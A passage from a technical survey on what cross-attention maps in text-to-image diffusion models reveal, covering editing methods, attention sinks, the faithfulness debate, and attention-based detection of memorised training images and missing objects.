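Hertz and colleagues concluded that layout depends on the cross-attention maps. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested what else those maps contain. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a red car" or "a horse standing in the park" and trained probes (small classifiers) to name the colour or animal from one word's attention map. With ten colours and ten animals, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Averaged over seven layers, accuracy was between 93% and 98% for the five animals they list and between 76% and 93% for the five colours. The probes could also partly identify the colour from the map for "car", with accuracy ranging from 16% for yellow to 80% for orange.

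This helps explain why word swaps can fail. When Liu and colleagues injected the source cross-attention maps at every layer, a dog did not turn completely into a rabbit, and a black car did not turn coral. Both edits worked when the team did not replace the cross-attention maps. To preserve the layout, they instead injected self-attention maps, which relate image positions to one another, in layers 4 to 14. Probes on the self-attention maps identified the five colours at about chance level and the five animals about half the time.

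Injecting cross-attention maps is therefore one way to preserve a layout, but not the only way, and Prompt-to-Prompt does not show that cross-attention normally determines the layout. The probe results are encouraging for forecasting because a classifier may be able to read content from a map that looks to a person like a plain bright patch. Still, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

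Edits designed for U-Nets transfer poorly to diffusion transformers. Shin and colleagues found that copying the full table of joint attention weights from the source run combines text weights from one prompt with text values from the other, and can change the image in unwanted ways. They instead replace only the image queries and keys, during roughly the first 20% of steps. Copying only the block of weights that relates image tokens to each other gave nearly identical results.

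*QK-Edit* (2026) uses much the same method on FLUX.1-dev, for the first 30% of steps. In pilot tests, the researchers set one block of the attention score table to zero at a time. When they zeroed the scores of image queries against text keys, FLUX failed to produce a proper image. Zeroing the scores of text queries against image keys had a negligible effect. They attribute the image's layout to the block of scores between image tokens.

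In both designs, a program can preserve the layout by keeping the attention between image positions fixed. That attention doesn't appear in any word's heat map, so a monitor that records only those maps would miss it.

### The neglected-object problem

Prompt-to-Prompt needs a first picture to copy from. A different method is needed when the model leaves out something in the prompt, for example when "a cat and a frog" produces only a cat. *Attend-and-Excite* calls this failure catastrophic neglect and corrects it during generation, without retraining the model.

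The method works on Stable Diffusion during the first half of a 50-step run. At each step, it runs the denoiser and averages the 16 × 16 cross-attention maps over heads and layers. It discards the marker for the start of the text, which consistently takes a high share of the weight, and applies softmax again to the remaining tokens. It then blurs the map A_s of each subject word s and computes

L_s = 1 − max(A_s)

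L = max(L_s) over all subject words

The loss L is high when some subject has no patch that gives it much weight. Suppose the highest value is 0.6 on the map for "cat" and 0.1 on the map for "frog". The two losses are 0.4 and 0.9, so L = 0.9, and only the frog affects the correction. The method computes the gradient ∇L, which gives the effect of each entry of the latent on the loss, and moves the latent a short distance against it:

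z′_t = z_t − α_t ∇L

Here α_t is the step size. The denoiser runs again on z′_t, and sampling continues from there. Without the blur, one patch could give the word a high weight because the patch resembles part of the object, such as an animal's silhouette, even though the object never forms.

One correction per step may not be enough, so at steps 0, 10 and 20 the method repeats it until the highest value for every subject reaches 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. The frog in the example passes the first threshold with 0.1, but it would need another correction if it still had that value at step 10. The thresholds rise gradually because too many corrections at once can push the latent outside the range the model can handle, which produces incoherent images.

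The researchers tested the method on 276 prompts that paired animals and coloured objects. They generated 64 images per prompt with each method, using the same seeds across methods. A captioning model described each image, and CLIP measured the similarity between the caption and the prompt. In a separate study, 65 people saw sets of images from four methods and chose the set that best matched the prompt.

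| Prompt | Caption similarity, unmodified model | Caption similarity, Attend-and-Excite | Votes, unmodified model | Votes, Attend-and-Excite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 0.767 | 0.806 | 2.32% | 90.70% |
| Animal and object | 0.793 | 0.830 | 13.92% | 77.64% |
| Two objects | 0.765 | 0.811 | 5.71% | 77.16% |

The remaining votes went to two earlier methods. The researchers also compared each image with each subject and kept the lower of the two CLIP scores. On that measure, the method scored at least 7% higher than the unmodified model for every type of prompt. None of these measures shows how many images contain both subjects, and CLIP scores can be misleading because a car shaped like a bird can score well for both. The votes are stronger evidence, and they leave little doubt that the method helps on simple prompts. Images of unusual pairs, such as an elephant with a sombrero,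 tended to look less realistic.

Later models still leave out objects named in the prompt. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) lists this neglect among the common failures of its four base models, which include versions of FLUX. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did markedly worse as prompts named more objects.

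### The map of an object that is not there

*Attend-and-Excite* also shows that attention maps can mislead when read as explanations. In its example with a cat and a frog, the unmodified model drew only the cat. The map for "cat" marked the cat correctly, but the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions, and the paper calls such maps "misleading and inaccurate". After the repair, both animals appeared and both maps marked them correctly, and the paper treats these maps as a faithful explanation.

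The improvement is informative because the loss requires a bright patch for "frog" but doesn't specify where, and the frog appeared where the map was bright. This agreement doesn't show that the weights on the map produced the frog. The map is also less useful for forecasting because it became reliable only once the object was present. An observer who sees a bright region on the "frog" map halfway through a run cannot tell from its location whether a frog is forming there.

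Other features of the map may work better than its location. According to *Delta-K* (2026), attention to missing concepts is persistently weak and unstable from step to step. A program could measure both the weakness and the instability without knowing where the object should be.

Prompt-to-Prompt replaces the attention maps directly, whereas *Attend-and-Excite* uses them to determine how to change the latent. The maps then change because the denoiser computes its queries from the latent. Self-attention and every other quantity that depends on the latent also change, so the frog's appearance cannot be credited to its attention map alone.

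Researchers have also reduced neglect by changing other parts of the model:

- *DOS* (2025) changes only the text embeddings, before sampling begins.
- *Delta-K* strengthens the keys of missing concepts, after a first exploratory pass.
- *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* adjusts the heads most relevant to a concept.
- *Training-free Conditional Object Composition for Multi-object Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) generates the picture in stages, which takes three to six times as long as *Attend-and-Excite* and sometimes leaves new objects only partly formed.

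If editing the embeddings, the keys, the heads or the latent can each bring back a missing object, the success of any one edit is weak evidence about why the object was missing. For example, editing the latent might restore an object that was missing because of a weak embedding.

### Removing one word at a time

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, studied the link between words and attention in Stable Diffusion by changing the prompt. They recorded cross-attention throughout the run and turned it into a map for each token. They removed one word from the prompt, kept the seed, and generated the image again. For each head, a "spike score" measures how far the distribution of token contributions diverged between the two runs. The prompts included combinations of objects and difficult relations between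 them. Maliha and Hougen report systematic patterns in where tokens take effect, how the meaning of the image drifts, and which heads specialise at different stages of denoising.

Comparing the pictures gives direct evidence of the removed word's effect. It tests a word's importance better than a heat map does, as the "bed" example from Kong and colleagues showed.

The spike score is harder to interpret, because the experiment changes the prompt and observes the attention. Some of the divergence arises because the attention weights must sum to one. Removing "ball" from the three-token example raises the weight of "dog" from 0.665 to 0.881, even if the other scores stay the same. Removing a word can also alter the embeddings of the other words, and once the two pictures begin to differ, their queries differ too. A high score therefore identifies a head whose attention responded to the removal.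 To test whether the head also caused the change in the picture, an experimenter could restore its original attention in the run without the word and see whether the missing content returned.

Experimenters can also change the prompt partway through a run. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) inserts a concept at a chosen step of an SDXL run and records whether it appears in the final picture. Attention maps tended to be stronger and more focused when the concept was inserted at a step where insertion usually succeeded. The paper compares these maps by eye. They show that attention and success tend to go together, but each map averages all the steps of a run, so it could not be used to predict the result before the run ends.

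### Control and explanation

*Prompt-to-Prompt* gives good evidence that editing attention can control an image's layout, and *Attend-and-Excite* gives good evidence that it can control whether an object appears. The evidence that attention explains why a particular image came out as it did is weaker, partly because the queries used to compute an attention map already reflect the starting noise, the earlier steps and the attention between image positions. A saved map may therefore record a layout that other parts of the model produced, and injecting it can reproduce that layout even if the map did not create it.

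The edited maps also differ from the heat maps that people look at. Hertz and colleagues average over heads only for display and keep each head's map separate when editing. Their edits inject a full set of maps, layer by layer and step by step, so the success of those edits doesn't establish that an observer could get the same information from one averaged heat map.

Some causes of what appears in an image don't show up in the attention maps for the prompt's words. Bae, Jo and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trace concepts to the part of cross-attention that turns text embeddings into updates to the latent, which the attention weights don't show. Newer models that use a chat model as text encoder add template tokens, which are fixed pieces of text around the user's words. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers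 in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that most of the image tokens' attention to text goes to these template tokens, and that interventions show the template tokens storing the identity of objects in deeper layers. In such a model, the map for "dog" could be dim while information about the dog reaches the picture through a template token. Heavy attention is not a reliable sign of influence either, since Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, removed the most-attended token without making pictures match their prompts any worse.

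The model also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* suggests that it may make these implicit decisions in different places from where it handles explicit instructions, so experiments that change the prompt's words could miss them. For instance, when an innocuous prompt leads to a nude figure, there is no word for an experimenter to swap, weaken or remove. Results may not carry over between models either. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* reports that causal tracing, another intervention method, fails to locate knowledge in SDXL.

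A safety system may not need a full explanation. A signal can predict unsafe images without causing them, provided the association holds on new prompts, and an edit can repair an image without revealing what went wrong. But prediction and repair each need their own test, and the editing experiments tested neither on unsafe content. Their images show cakes, vehicles, landscapes and animals, and their prompts name what should appear. Nudity is a state of a figure that could also appear clothed, and violence often depends on what one figure does to another. *Attend-and-Excite* lists relations between objects, such as "riding on", among its open problems. It also suggests, without testing the idea, that requiring low attention for a subject might handle "not" in a prompt. Suppressing unwanted content would need this kind of control, but the paper's published results are about making missing objects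 appear.

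## Removing attention and the dispute over faithfulness

Edits to attention can change a picture without showing that an attention map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the model's output. It helps to ask three separate questions about a map:

- **Location:** does the map for a word mark the place where its object appears?
- **Influence:** does changing the attention change the image?
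- **Need:** would the content disappear without the token that received the attention?

An attention map can correctly locate an object that would appear even without the matching word. In the hospital picture that Kong and colleagues regenerated, the map for "bed" marked the bed correctly, but the bed stayed when they deleted the word. DAAM's overlap scores measure how well the maps locate objects, and the Prompt-to-Prompt edits show that attention influences the image. To test whether something is necessary for the content, researchers have to remove it and see whether the content remains.

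### The dispute in language research

Researchers debated the same problem in language models before image generators. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models for a range of language tasks. They compared attention weights with gradient-based importance, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, and often found no correlation. They also found attention weights that were very different from the originals but left the prediction unchanged. They concluded that standard attention does not provide a meaningful explanation.

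The second result can arise, for example, when a model judges a film review in which "brilliant" and "moving" have identical value vectors. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two words then give the same output as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, so a heat map that singles out "brilliant" is only one of many that fit the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search treated the weights as free-standing numbers, detached from the network that computes them. A trained model might never produce the alternative weights. They proposed four other tests:

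- Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, the task doesn't need attention and can't settle the dispute.
- Train the same model from several random seeds, to see how much its attention varies anyway.
- Give the weights to a simple network that reads each word without context, and see whether they help it.
- Train a whole second model to make the same predictions with different attention.

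The simple network did poorly when it used the second model's weights. This suggests that the original weights captured a relation between words and answers that the alternatives lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that an explanation must be the only one possible.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both positions rest mainly on experiments, and cites a view that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken. They extract the part of the attention matrix that affects the output and report that this part has a causal role. Even on their account, a raw attention matrix can include weights that do not affect the output.

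Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation has to be unique. Uniqueness matters little for predicting the output but a great deal for changing it by editing the attention, because other attention weights may produce the same output.

### Masking the most attended tokens

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning. According to a common account, they arise because softmax forces every position to distribute all of its attention, so a position with nothing relevant to attend to puts it on a token that does little. In language models the sink is often the first token, and removing it can damage the output.

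Wu and Summa tested whether Stable Diffusion 3 needs its sinks. For each head, layer and step, they averaged the attention that each token received from all positions in the joint sequence:

m_j = (1/N) Σ_i A_ij

Here A_ij is the attention weight from position i to token j, and N is the number of positions. The sink is the token with the highest m_j. At layer 12, the sink received 9.47% of the attention on average. With about 4,400 tokens in the sequence, an even share would be 0.02%.

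To mask a sink, they subtracted 10,000 from its scores before softmax. This reduces the sink's weight almost to zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. In the example with "dog", "ball" and "grass", masking "dog" raises the weight of "ball" from 0.245 to 0.731 and that of "grass" from 0.090 to 0.269.

Wu and Summa generated images with and without masking, using the same seeds, for 553 prompts from GenEval, a benchmark that covers objects, counts, colours and positions. They evaluated the images with CLIP-T (another name for the CLIP score), HPS-v2 (a model trained to predict which images people prefer) and LPIPS (a measure of how different two images look, with zero for identical images).

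| Tokens masked at each head and step | Change in CLIP-T (95% interval) | Change in HPS-v2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top one, layer 12 | −0.0005 (−0.0017 to +0.0007) | +0.0003 | 0.189 |
| Top one, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 (−0.0001 to +0.0020) | +0.0001 | 0.242 |
| Top five, layer 12 | +0.0011 (+0.0003 to +0.0020) | −0.0020 | 0.314 |

Masking the top token at layer 12 cut its share of attention from 9.47% to less than 0.001%, yet CLIP-T barely changed from its usual value of about 0.33. An evaluation with a visual question-answering model, which doesn't rely on CLIP, showed no difference either. A smaller test on SDXL with 100 prompts gave the same result.

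The pictures changed noticeably. To check whether masking any token would have done this, Wu and Summa ran a separate comparison on 64 prompts, this time masking the same token in every head at layer 12. Masking the sink gave an LPIPS of 0.347, more than six times the 0.053 for a random token. With five tokens masked, the values were 0.436 and 0.104, a ratio of about four. In the example images, the layout, viewpoint and style changed but the subject stayed the same. The sinks therefore influenced the image, although they were not needed for it to match the prompt.

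That conclusion depends on coarse measures. Suppose losing a requested object lowers an image's CLIP-T by 0.05. If masking caused this in one image out of 100, the average would fall by 0.0005, the same change as in the first row. CLIP-T is also a poor measure of content that the prompt doesn't mention, so an unrequested nude figure could appear or vanish with little effect on the score. HPS-v2 did fall with heavier masking. When Wu and Summa masked ten or more tokens, masking sinks lowered it more than masking random tokens did.

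They also did not establish which tokens the sinks were. Of 48,000 recorded sinks, 47,999 were text tokens, but these could have been words, padding or markers. If most were padding, we can infer little from the result about a map on which "dog" is bright. The experiment masked sinks in at most three of the model's 24 layers, so the other layers could have made up for the loss. None of the tests concerned unsafe content.

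### Models that do need their sinks

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* reports similar experiments on newer models. In FLUX.1, common sinks included an early text position, the last text position before the image tokens, and the bottom-left corner of the image. Removing these for the whole run lowered the GenEval score from 67.14 to 64.81. GenEval uses object detectors, so it can penalize a missing or miscounted object that CLIP-T might not. The small drop suggests that removing sinks does some harm.

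Infinity-2B is an autoregressive model that builds an image from coarse to fine. Removing its first token, which acts as a sink, near the start of generation cut the GenEval score from 64.56 to 11.37, but removing it a few stages later only cut the score to 62.90. That token represents the whole canvas at the coarsest scale, so the early damage may come from losing its content rather than from losing a sink.

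Qwen-Image is a counterexample among diffusion transformers. Its main sinks are the template tokens around the user's prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* tested their role by running one denoising step for "An apple" and one for "A banana", then copying the banana run's queries, keys and values into the apple run, one attention head at a time. The apple did not turn into a banana when the researchers started with the heads that attended most to the prompt's words, but it did after about 18% of the 1,440 heads when they started with those that attended least.

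The heads that attend most to a prompt word contribute most to its averaged heat map, but in this experiment they contributed least to the object's identity. A second test, on full runs, had a similar result. Switching off the 288 heads that attended most to the prompt, for the last 80% of the steps, lowered the GenEval score only from 76.1 to 75.5, while switching off 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3.

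The researchers traced how the template tokens acquire the object's identity. Blocking their attention to the prompt's words left the apple largely intact, but blocking their attention to the image erased it within the first two layers. The information apparently passes from the words to the image in the first layer, and from the image to the template tokens in the second. Later layers can then read it from the template tokens. These tokens don't hold all the information, though, since replacing them with those from the banana run disrupted the apple but never produced a banana.

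A heavily attended token can be dispensable in Stable Diffusion 3 and important in Qwen-Image. The difference may come partly from the tests, since masking a token in one layer is a much weaker intervention than transplanting whole heads. But an engineer can't assume that a result about attention sinks will hold for another model.

### A layer that carries the meaning

*Seg4Diff* disturbed one layer of Stable Diffusion 3 at a time instead of removing tokens. It blurred each image position's attention weights over the text tokens, replacing each weight with roughly the average over five neighbouring tokens. The blur keeps the total attention to the text but obscures which word receives it.

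Blurring attention in the ninth layer made the model produce images unrelated to the prompt. Blurring it in any other layer caused minor damage and mostly preserved the content. The ninth layer's maps also outlined objects best, and its text tokens had unusually long value vectors compared with its image tokens. This is the best evidence so far that an attention map can be faithful, because the layer with the most accurate maps is also the one where disturbing attention does the most harm.

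The evidence consists of example images and similarity scores, and the researchers ran the model without its T5 text encoder to save memory. Still, the result shows why the choice of layer matters. Wu and Summa masked tokens in layers 6, 12 and 18, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen in layer 9. Averaging a map over all 24 layers would also dilute the contribution of the most important layer. Stable Diffusion 3.5 shows a similar pattern at layer 9, but in FLUX.1 the corresponding layers are 12 and 17.

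### Large weights on small values

Attention maps leave out the value vectors, so a token can be bright on the map and contribute little. If the value vector for "dog" in the three-token example were zero, the layer's update would be 0.245 × V_ball + 0.090 × V_grass. Masking "dog" would change the update to 0.731 × V_ball + 0.269 × V_grass, which has the same balance between ball and grass but is about three times as large. A token with a zero value vector can therefore still influence the image by taking weight from other tokens. This might explain how masking a sink can change a picture's appearance but not its subject, although Wu and Summa did not test this.

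Setting a token's value vector to zero, while leaving the attention weights alone, separates the two effects. If the value was already zero, nothing changes. *Exploring Attention Sinks* tested both interventions on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks. In FLUX.1, blocking attention to the sinks lowered four quality measures by 0.19% on average, and zeroing their values lowered them by 0.71%. In Infinity-2B, the losses were 2.79% and 5.45%. The values of these sinks were evidently not all close to zero. But the larger losses from zeroing don't prove that the values held useful content, because zeroing a value also shrinks the update.

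One correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. In the example, this would correctly give "dog" a score of zero. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for language models, credits Kobayashi and colleagues with a method of this kind.

But a long vector can also be uninformative. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) added register tokens, which are extra learned tokens with no text or image content of their own. They then trained probes to identify the image's class from each register. The probes' accuracy was about 90% for some registers and about 2% for others, and it was lowest for the registers with the largest feature vectors. Feature vectors are not value vectors, so this is only indirect evidence about the correction.

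### Concepts that enter through other tokens

An attention map for one word can also mislead because the text encoder spreads that word's meaning to other tokens. In CLIP's encoder, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the start marker contains nothing about the prompt and the end marker can contain all of it. Some versions of Stable Diffusion repeat the end marker as padding, so dozens of tokens can carry the prompt's meaning.

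*Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion still drew glasses after the researchers set the embedding of the word "glasses" to zero, because the end tokens had kept the concept. When the researchers instead zeroed all the end tokens and kept the words, the image still had much the same meaning.

This redundancy is a problem for removal tests as well as for maps. If either the word or the end tokens can supply the glasses, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary. An experimenter has to remove both together to find out whether the model needs at least one of them.

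When a prompt's words and end token conflict, the generated image tends to match the end token. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end tokens between the prompts in each of 3,000 pairs. The resulting images were more likely to match the prompt that supplied the end token than the one that supplied the words.

*Padding Tone* (2025) measured how much meaning the end token and the padding hold. Using 500 prompts with ten seeds each, the researchers replaced chosen tokens with "clean" ones, taken from an encoded prompt of only padding. When they kept only the end token, the CLIP score was 0.30 for SDXL, compared with 0.34 for the full prompt, and 0.31 for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.33.

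The role of the remaining padding depended on the model:

- Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, whose text encoders stayed fixed during training, effectively ignored it.
- Two models whose text encoders had been trained for image generation stored a good deal of the prompt's meaning in it.
- FLUX.1 received padding with almost no meaning but wrote information into it during denoising. With the prompt's words replaced throughout the run, the padding alone gave a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for clean padding.

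In FLUX.1, the padding tokens seemed to hold visual style more than subject matter. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cozy living room, the output from the padding alone had a cozy style but otherwise matched the prompt poorly.

*TRCE* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on unsafe content. The researchers took prompts that implied nudity and zeroed the attention maps of different numbers of end tokens. The model drew the requested man or woman in clothes when all of these maps were zeroed, but nudity returned when only one or two were left. The published evidence is a set of example images, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Still, it shows that a monitor covering the map of every ordinary word could miss the tokens that introduce nudity.

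### What an alarm and a repair require

A detector can use attention maps to predict unsafe images even if the maps don't faithfully explain the model's output, as long as its true-positive and false-positive rates remain acceptable on new prompts and seeds. Operators would have to check those rates again after changing the model or its text encoder, since the token that carries a concept in one model may not carry it in another. They would also have to test prompts written to evade the detector, because an attacker may find wording for which the maps no longer predict unsafe images.

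A targeted repair has to change whatever produces the unsafe content, so it requires knowing the cause. Suppressing a suspicious word's attention map can fail if the end tokens carry the same meaning, and *TRCE* found that suppressing all but one or two of those tokens can also fail. A visible change in the image does not prove that the repair worked, because masking an attention sink can rearrange a scene without removing its subject. A convincing test would keep the prompt and seed fixed, check for the unsafe content itself, and compare the repair with a random edit of the same size.

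The repair must also leave the rest of the picture unchanged, which is difficult when one token carries several concepts. *STEDiff* (2026) cites earlier findings that the padded end tokens are crucial to image quality and entangle concepts so much that none can be edited alone. In an example from *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026), removing the padding preserved the baby that the prompt asked for, but removing the end token replaced the baby with a group of people.

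## Forecasting copied training images and missing objects from attention

Researchers have tested attention as a forecasting signal mainly on two failures: near-copies of training images and images that leave out a requested object. Both are easy to check, the first by comparing the output with the training image and the second by running an object detector.

### Attention entropy and memorised prompts

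Some prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training picture with almost any seed, often because the training data contained many copies of it. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's attention on known memorised prompts with its attention on 500 ordinary prompts written by GPT-4.

On ordinary prompts, the start marker received more than 80% of the attention at every step. Its embedding contains no information about the prompt, so the small share of attention left for the other tokens is evidently enough to convey the prompt's meaning. The marker's share also grew during sampling. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because the late steps mostly remove noise from a picture whose main content is already in place, and so depend little on the text.

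For memorised prompts, by contrast, attention stayed on particular words, or on the end marker and padding, until the end of the run. Ren and colleagues call these tokens "trigger tokens", although no attacker planted them. The model has overfitted to their embeddings, so every part of the picture can draw on the same few tokens.

To measure the difference, they used attention entropy:

E_t = −Σ ā_i log ā_i

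Here ā_i is the average weight on token i at step t, taken over all layers, heads and image positions. If an ordinary prompt puts 0.85 on the start marker and 0.05 on each of three other tokens, its entropy is about 0.59. A memorised prompt with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has an entropy of about 1.28. Memorised prompts have higher entropy late in the run, even though their attention is fixed on a few tokens, because ordinary prompts concentrate even more heavily on a single token.

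Memorised prompts have higher attention entropy than ordinary prompts throughout generation in Stable Diffusion 2.0, and after the first steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In those first steps, ordinary prompts have higher entropy because the model is still gathering information from many of their words. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) summarises the finding as lower entropy for memorised prompts, which is true only of the first steps in version 1.4. A threshold set in the wrong direction would flag ordinary prompts.

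A removal test gives better evidence that the trigger tokens matter. Ren and colleagues masked every token except the start marker, one at a time, beginning with those that received the least attention. Ordinary pictures soon changed, but memorised pictures stayed almost the same until more than 60% of the tokens were masked, then changed quickly after 90%. Reproducing a training image therefore depends on the heavily attended tokens and little else.

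### Two scores, at opposite ends of the run

The main detection score is the sum of two averages over the last fifth of the steps (the last ten in a run of 50). The first is the average entropy, and the second is the average change in the entropy of the end marker and padding since the first step. The reason for adding the second term is unclear, because Ren and colleagues report that this entropy falls more slowly for memorised prompts, which would make the second term smaller for those prompts and counteract the first.

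This score comes too late to intercept images early. The second score needs only the first step. At that step, attention entropy overlapped between the two groups in most of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers, but clearly separated them in the fourth and fifteenth. Ren and colleagues used the fourth layer.

| Score | Caught, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Caught, Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Seconds per prompt |
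|---|---|---|---|
| Last fifth of the steps | 99.7% | 88.1% | 1.745 and 4.220 |
| First step, fourth layer | 98.0% | 97.7% | 0.116 and 0.281 |

Both scores wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary prompts. These results are very good, but a score could do well on this test by responding to the style of the prompt, because the memorised prompts are captions from the web, such as "Foyer painted in WHITE", while GPT-4 wrote all the ordinary ones. The team also picked the layer using the same collections of prompts it tested on.

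### What later tests found

Two 2026 studies repeated the comparison with a harder set of 500 ordinary prompts, drawn from COCO captions, real users and GPT-4, and allowed only 1% false positives. The attention-entropy score did much worse.

| Signal | Caught in Huang and colleagues' test, version 1.4 | Caught in Lian and colleagues' test, version 1.4 | Caught in Lian and colleagues' test, version 2.0 |
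|---|---|---|---|
| Attention entropy | 62.2% | 42.7% | 10.5% |
| Size of the guidance difference | 91.4% | 34.3% | 20.6% |
| Sharpness of the probability landscape | 84.8% | 82.8% | 50.2% |
| Size of each latent update | 90.4% | – | – |
| A few attention heads | – | 78.1% | 54.2% |

*Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the latent-update signal, which compares how far the latent moves at each step with the usual distance on 50 ordinary prompts. Memorised prompts produce a large guidance difference εp − ε∅, which the guidance scale multiplies, so the latent moves unusually far. The signal doesn't require attention maps, and it detected 92.2% of memorised prompts within the first three steps.

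The guidance difference detected 91.4% of memorised prompts in one test and 34.3% in the other, even though both tests used the same model. In such comparisons, the details of the set-up can therefore matter more than the choice of signal.

The second study, by Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, shows that attention itself may be less to blame than averaging. Classifier-free guidance already runs the model with and without the prompt, so each head produces two attention maps. The study scores a head by how much they differ:

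S = 1 − (A_c · A_u) / (‖A_c‖ ‖A_u‖)

A_c and A_u are the maps with and without the prompt, written as vectors. The score is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and rises towards 1 as they diverge. A few heads in the first four layers scored far above the rest for memorised prompts, while the scores for ordinary prompts were much more even. Adding up the highest scores in two of these layers gave the detection rates in the table, which are well above those for entropy averaged over every head.

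Lian and colleagues also tested whether these heads cause the copying. In each of the first four layers, they weakened the three heads with the highest scores, the three with the lowest, or three at random. Weakening the top three greatly reduced the similarity to the training image, weakening random heads reduced it moderately, and weakening the bottom three made almost no difference. The heads that predict the copying therefore also help produce it, which has been shown for few other attention signals.

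*You Don't Need All That Attention* explains part of the entropy score's weakness. It found that the start marker received most of the attention for both memorised and ordinary prompts. In near-exact copies, attention to the end marker was higher than normal throughout the run. In "template" copies, which repeat a training image with small variations, this attention was lower than normal in the early steps and about normal later. The tokens with unusual peaks also varied between prompts, so a rule that checks fixed positions will miss some copies.

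### Suppressing the copy

Ren and colleagues based their repair on their diagnosis. Before softmax, it multiplies the start marker's score by a factor C and masks the end marker and padding. With C between 1.1 and 1.25, average similarity to the training images fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. Making only one of these changes left some copies intact, and setting C to 2 lost details such as the identity of a named celebrity. The repair did not measurably slow generation, and FID improved, probably because the pictures became more varied.

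They also used entropy during fine-tuning, dropping training examples whose entropy was too high. Similarity fell to about 0.2 with little effect on how well pictures matched their prompts, and training took no longer.

The inference-time attention repair avoids slowing generation only if the operator applies it to every request. Huang and colleagues applied it only after a detection, with the detector set to 1% false positives. This reduced the share of copies from 57.4% to 29.2%, but raised the average time per image from 1.74 to 2.88 seconds because a late detection means restarting generation. On a fine-tuned version of the same model, the repair changed none of the reported measures, which suggests that the detector never triggered. Their own method pulls an abnormal latent back into its usual range without restarting. On the original model, it eliminated the copies and took 1.76 seconds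 per image, but lowered the CLIP score from 32.3 to 29.0, compared with 31.7 for the attention repair.

A more selective repair acts only on the heads that Lian and colleagues identified. It subtracts from each head's output the part that lies along the difference between the runs with and without the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this cut average similarity from 0.51 to 0.16, while the CLIP score fell from 0.301 to 0.259. On ordinary prompts, the CLIP score barely changed. Extending the repair to all 16 layers reduced similarity further, to 0.07, but the CLIP score dropped to 0.174, so the images had also lost much of the content described in the prompt.

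The evidence for newer models is limited because the old prompts rarely trigger copying in them. Of the 500 memorised prompts, only 32 made Stable Diffusion 3 produce an image above a lenient similarity threshold of 0.30. The repair lowered the average similarity for those 32 from 0.34 to 0.22.

### HEaD+ and the missing object

A new seed often helps when an object is missing, though it seldom helps with a memorised prompt. In *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 2 drew all the objects in only 30.61% of runs with four-object prompts, but that for 79.87% of those prompts at least one of 11 seeds gave a complete picture. Their system, HEaD+, predicts partway through a run whether an object will be missing and, if so, restarts with another seed.

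To train HEaD+, the researchers generated about 45,000 images from 4,100 prompts with 11 seeds each, saving the attention maps and provisional pictures at 18 steps. GPT-3.5 extracted the objects named in each prompt, and an object detector, OWLv2, labeled each one as present or missing in the finished image. HEaD+ therefore learns to predict OWLv2's labels, including its mistakes.

The network classifies each object separately as present or absent, using the object's attention map, its name and the predicted final image, which is the sampler's current estimate of the clean latent decoded into pixels. CLIP turns the predicted image and the name into features, a small convolutional network processes the attention map, and a transformer combines the results to classify the object. If any object is classified as absent, the run restarts.

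Betti and colleagues then trained versions without one of the inputs and tested them at step 25 of 50.

| Inputs | Failures correctly stopped | Successes correctly allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Name and attention map | 62.35% | 93.82% |
| Name and predicted image | 74.84% | 91.21% |
| Predicted image and attention map | 33.72% | 95.22% |
| All three | 76.95% | 93.40% |

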